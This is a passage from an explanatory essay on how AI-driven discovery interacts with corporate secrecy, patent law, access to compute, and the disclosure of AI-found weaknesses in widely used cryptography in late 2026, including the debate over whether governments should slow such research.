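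Companies have more reason to keep discoveries to themselves when those discoveries improve AI itself. Google used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its own data centres and to simplify circuits in its own chips. Cunningham also points to a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 made a program 427 times as fast with an experimental set of tools, but only 190 times as fast with Anthropic's standard set. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service also forbid customers from using a model's output to build competing models, which protects the company's lead over the next-best model.

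Companies may also impose such restrictions for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company restricts for safety and how much for profit, because keeping a dangerous ability from criminals also keeps it from competitors. They also can't count the discoveries that companies have never mentioned, so the public record probably makes the industry look more open than it is.

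### Inventions without an inventor

A patent lets a company publish an invention and still stop others from using it, usually until 20 years after filing. Cunningham predicts a "land-grab", with firms rushing to patent discoveries that someone else would soon have made. Suppose a firm patents an invention six months before someone else would have made it. Without the patent, the public would have waited six months longer and then had 19 and a half years of competitive prices.

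Patents do more good where an idea costs much more to test than to come up with. A company that pays for drug trials needs some protection from rivals who would copy the tested drug. If a laboratory published a million promising molecules, other companies might not be able to patent them, and so might not pay to test them. Governments can also protect the investment in other ways. American regulators already block generic copies of a new kind of drug for about five years, whether or not it has a patent.

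Most countries require the inventor named on a patent to be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. An American appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), and the UK Supreme Court did the same in December 2023. People can still patent what they invent with AI. Under US Patent and Trademark Office guidance from November 2025, examiners treat an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment. They ask whether a person conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete, working invention.

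Whether a person or a model had the idea can therefore matter financially. Researchers who write that AI generated their main ideas, as those behind the spanning tree algorithm did, could hardly swear that they conceived them. (American courts also treat a mathematical method on its own as an abstract idea, which nobody can patent.) Applicants thus have a reason to play down the model's part, and the patent office relies largely on their signed declarations.

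Computing that makes invention easier may also make more inventions too obvious to patent. In the United States nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious, at the time of filing, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) the Supreme Court added that an invention may be obvious if it was one of a limited number of predictable options that such a person had good reason to try. A chemist working by hand might try ten variants of a molecule. If ordinary chemists have AI agents that can assess 100,000 variants over a weekend, many more molecules may count as obvious.

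The law professor Ryan Abbott argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that once inventive machines are standard equipment, courts should judge obviousness by what a machine would find, and that a capable enough machine would leave little or nothing to patent. This would largely prevent a rush to patent machine-made discoveries, because those easy enough to set off a rush would be too obvious to protect.

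The standard would be hard to apply. An examiner could give the problem to a model trained only on text from before the filing date, but stating the problem clearly might reveal the inventive step. The examiner would also have to decide whether an invention that appears in one run out of 1,000 is obvious, and how much compute to assume a person of ordinary skill has. If that person were assumed to have 10,000 agents, small firms would lose patents on inventions they had found with much more effort.

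### Whether discovery gathers where the chips are

If computing power can produce discoveries, those who own most of it could make most of the discoveries. Channing and Ghosh cite a survey in which only 10% of scientists had access to state-of-the-art hardware. In Africa, about 5% of AI researchers have enough computing power for complex tasks. Researchers there may need six days to run an experiment and adjust it, compared with 30 minutes in the G7 countries, which allows them five attempts a month instead of 1,440.

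OpenAI spent millions of dollars on its Navier–Stokes run, which few mathematics departments could afford, but new answers to the physics problems in TheoPhysEval cost a few dollars each. Prices for a given level of performance are also falling quickly, and weaker competitors soon catch up. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said they expected the hacking abilities of the best models to become broadly available within the year despite companies' restrictions, though CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no specific classified evidence. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put Chinese models either level with American ones in this field or slightly less than a year behind.

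One reason for the short gap is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports a warning from American agencies that companies based in China were doing this on an industrial scale, gaining restricted abilities faster and more cheaply than by developing their own. The officials are concerned with security and have reason to stress urgency. Distillation can also copy scientific skills.

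How much a year's delay matters depends on what the leaders do with their discoveries. In the apple-picking model, the first to get a taller robot picks the apples that have just come within reach. A university that gets the same robot a year later finds mostly what the leader overlooked. If the leader has published everything, the university loses some credit but can still use the results. If the leader has patented them or kept them secret, the university can't freely use them, even though a cheaper AI model is now available.

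Delayed access to the newest models matters least for problems that the leading companies ignore. A company has little reason to use compute on a disease whose patients can't pay for a drug, so researchers could still discover a lot about it with last year's model. Researchers in poorer countries would then need laboratories and trials more than the newest model.

### Chips that the public pays for

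Several governments now provide compute for science. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and other resources contributed by agencies and companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs, opened fully in July 2025. The European Union gives researchers and small companies time on its supercomputers through "AI factories", and India subsidises GPU rental.

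If it ran without a break, Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to look for a new training method, so Isambard-AI could support about 16,000 projects of that size a year. Scientists can use its chips for open models, simulations and models of their own. But they can't run the strongest models on it, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders run copies of theirs on public machines, so a government also has to pay for access to those.

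Channing and Ghosh describe other practical obstacles. Engineers designed many scientific supercomputers to read a few very large files, so AI training that reads millions of small ones can strain these machines. Complicated applications for computing time favour institutions that already have technical staff. Adding chips also doesn't organise the data. In one project, people spent 329.5 hours over six months making nine files from a cancer imaging archive compatible.

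### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Some discoveries are dangerous to publish. Online security depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to undo. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits at once, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a reasonable time. A mathematical discovery could make such a calculation easy to undo, which would expose everyone who relied on it.

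In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies announced this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They said they had found the weaknesses separately, that these lay in the underlying mathematics, and that the public faced no immediate threat. The findings don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms.

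VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been talking to the government since the summer. They said they had not cracked encryption but now believed they plausibly could with enough compute. If they are right, the security of the encryption that protects ordinary people depends partly on nobody paying for the compute to search for a way to break it.

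On 2 December, American agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

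Accounts conflict on whether the government also stopped the research. VandeHei writes that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work, and that new rules could require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules might limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses with AI. But Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. In their joint statement, the companies don't mention a pause and defend testing models' cryptographic abilities as best practice.

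The companies restricted access to their findings and withheld their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In July Anthropic had published its attack on HAWK, but no system in use depended on HAWK.

### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people have reason to trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would hold back defenders without stopping their adversaries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products,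 but Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that independent experts as well as industry think controls on research would harm national security.

The timing also supports her. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said in July that AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms. It is much easier to fix weaknesses in the new algorithms before everyone has adopted them.

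However, Goldwasser's argument is weaker if adversaries mostly copy, because a pause would then slow both sides by leaving less new research to steal. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. But two companies made findings of this kind separately within months, which suggests that strong models can lead people to them without theft. The two companies are not fully independent, since they read the same papers and hire from the same small group of experts, although a foreign laboratory can read those papers too.

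Secrecy also makes the public response worse. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes security engineers trying to infer the weakness from official advice about which algorithms to remove. One suspected an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, and the security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was broken. Cryptographers call a curve "broken" if any attack beats the expected difficulty, which is about 2^128 steps for a curve of this size. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be 268 million times as fast, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need 40,000 years. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether an attack is impractical like this one or an emergency, and Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down.

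He also objects to letting the NSA control the information. An agency that breaks codes may prefer to keep a weakness for its own use, and seeing every finding first would give it more chances to do so. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST, the civilian standards agency, speaking for the government. The NSA's influence may already reach well beyond cryptography. VandeHei says that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

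### How long a secret lasts

Governments have kept mathematical discoveries secret before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented essentially the same encryption method as RSA, which still protects much of the internet. Three researchers in the United States reinvented and published it in 1977, but Britain did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997. By 1974 IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academics published it about 16 years later.

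AI will probably shorten such intervals, because a search that is easy for one laboratory soon becomes easy for others. Suppose five other laboratories each have a 5% chance per month of finding the same weakness. The chance that none of them has found it is 21% after six months and 5% after a year. The companies' plan to replace their systems by mid-2027 would take up about the first six months.

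Even a vague announcement helps others make the same discovery sooner, because it shows that there is something to find. Suppose a search for a way to break an encryption method costs $1 million, and success would be worth $100 million to a hostile government. If its experts put the chance of success at 0.5%, the search isn't worth the money. If the announcement leads them to raise their estimate to 10%, the search has an expected value of $10 million. But without an announcement, few organisations would hurry to replace their encryption.

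New encryption doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock later. A password stolen this way may be useless by then, but a medical record or an informant's name can stay sensitive for decades. Each year that an attack on the old encryption stays unknown helps protect such data, even after every system has been upgraded.

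Time is most useful when people have a defence to build. For cryptography they already have the post-quantum standards, and for a software flaw they can write a fix. If a model found an easier way to make a dangerous virus, developing and distributing a vaccine could take much longer than another laboratory would need to repeat the discovery. Jimenez and colleagues therefore want controls on the search itself. They recommend restricting what AI scientists can do in fields such as biology and chemistry, and testing systems for dangerous abilities before release. They also recommend coordinating between countries, because a limit observed in only one country would leave laboratories elsewhere free to search.
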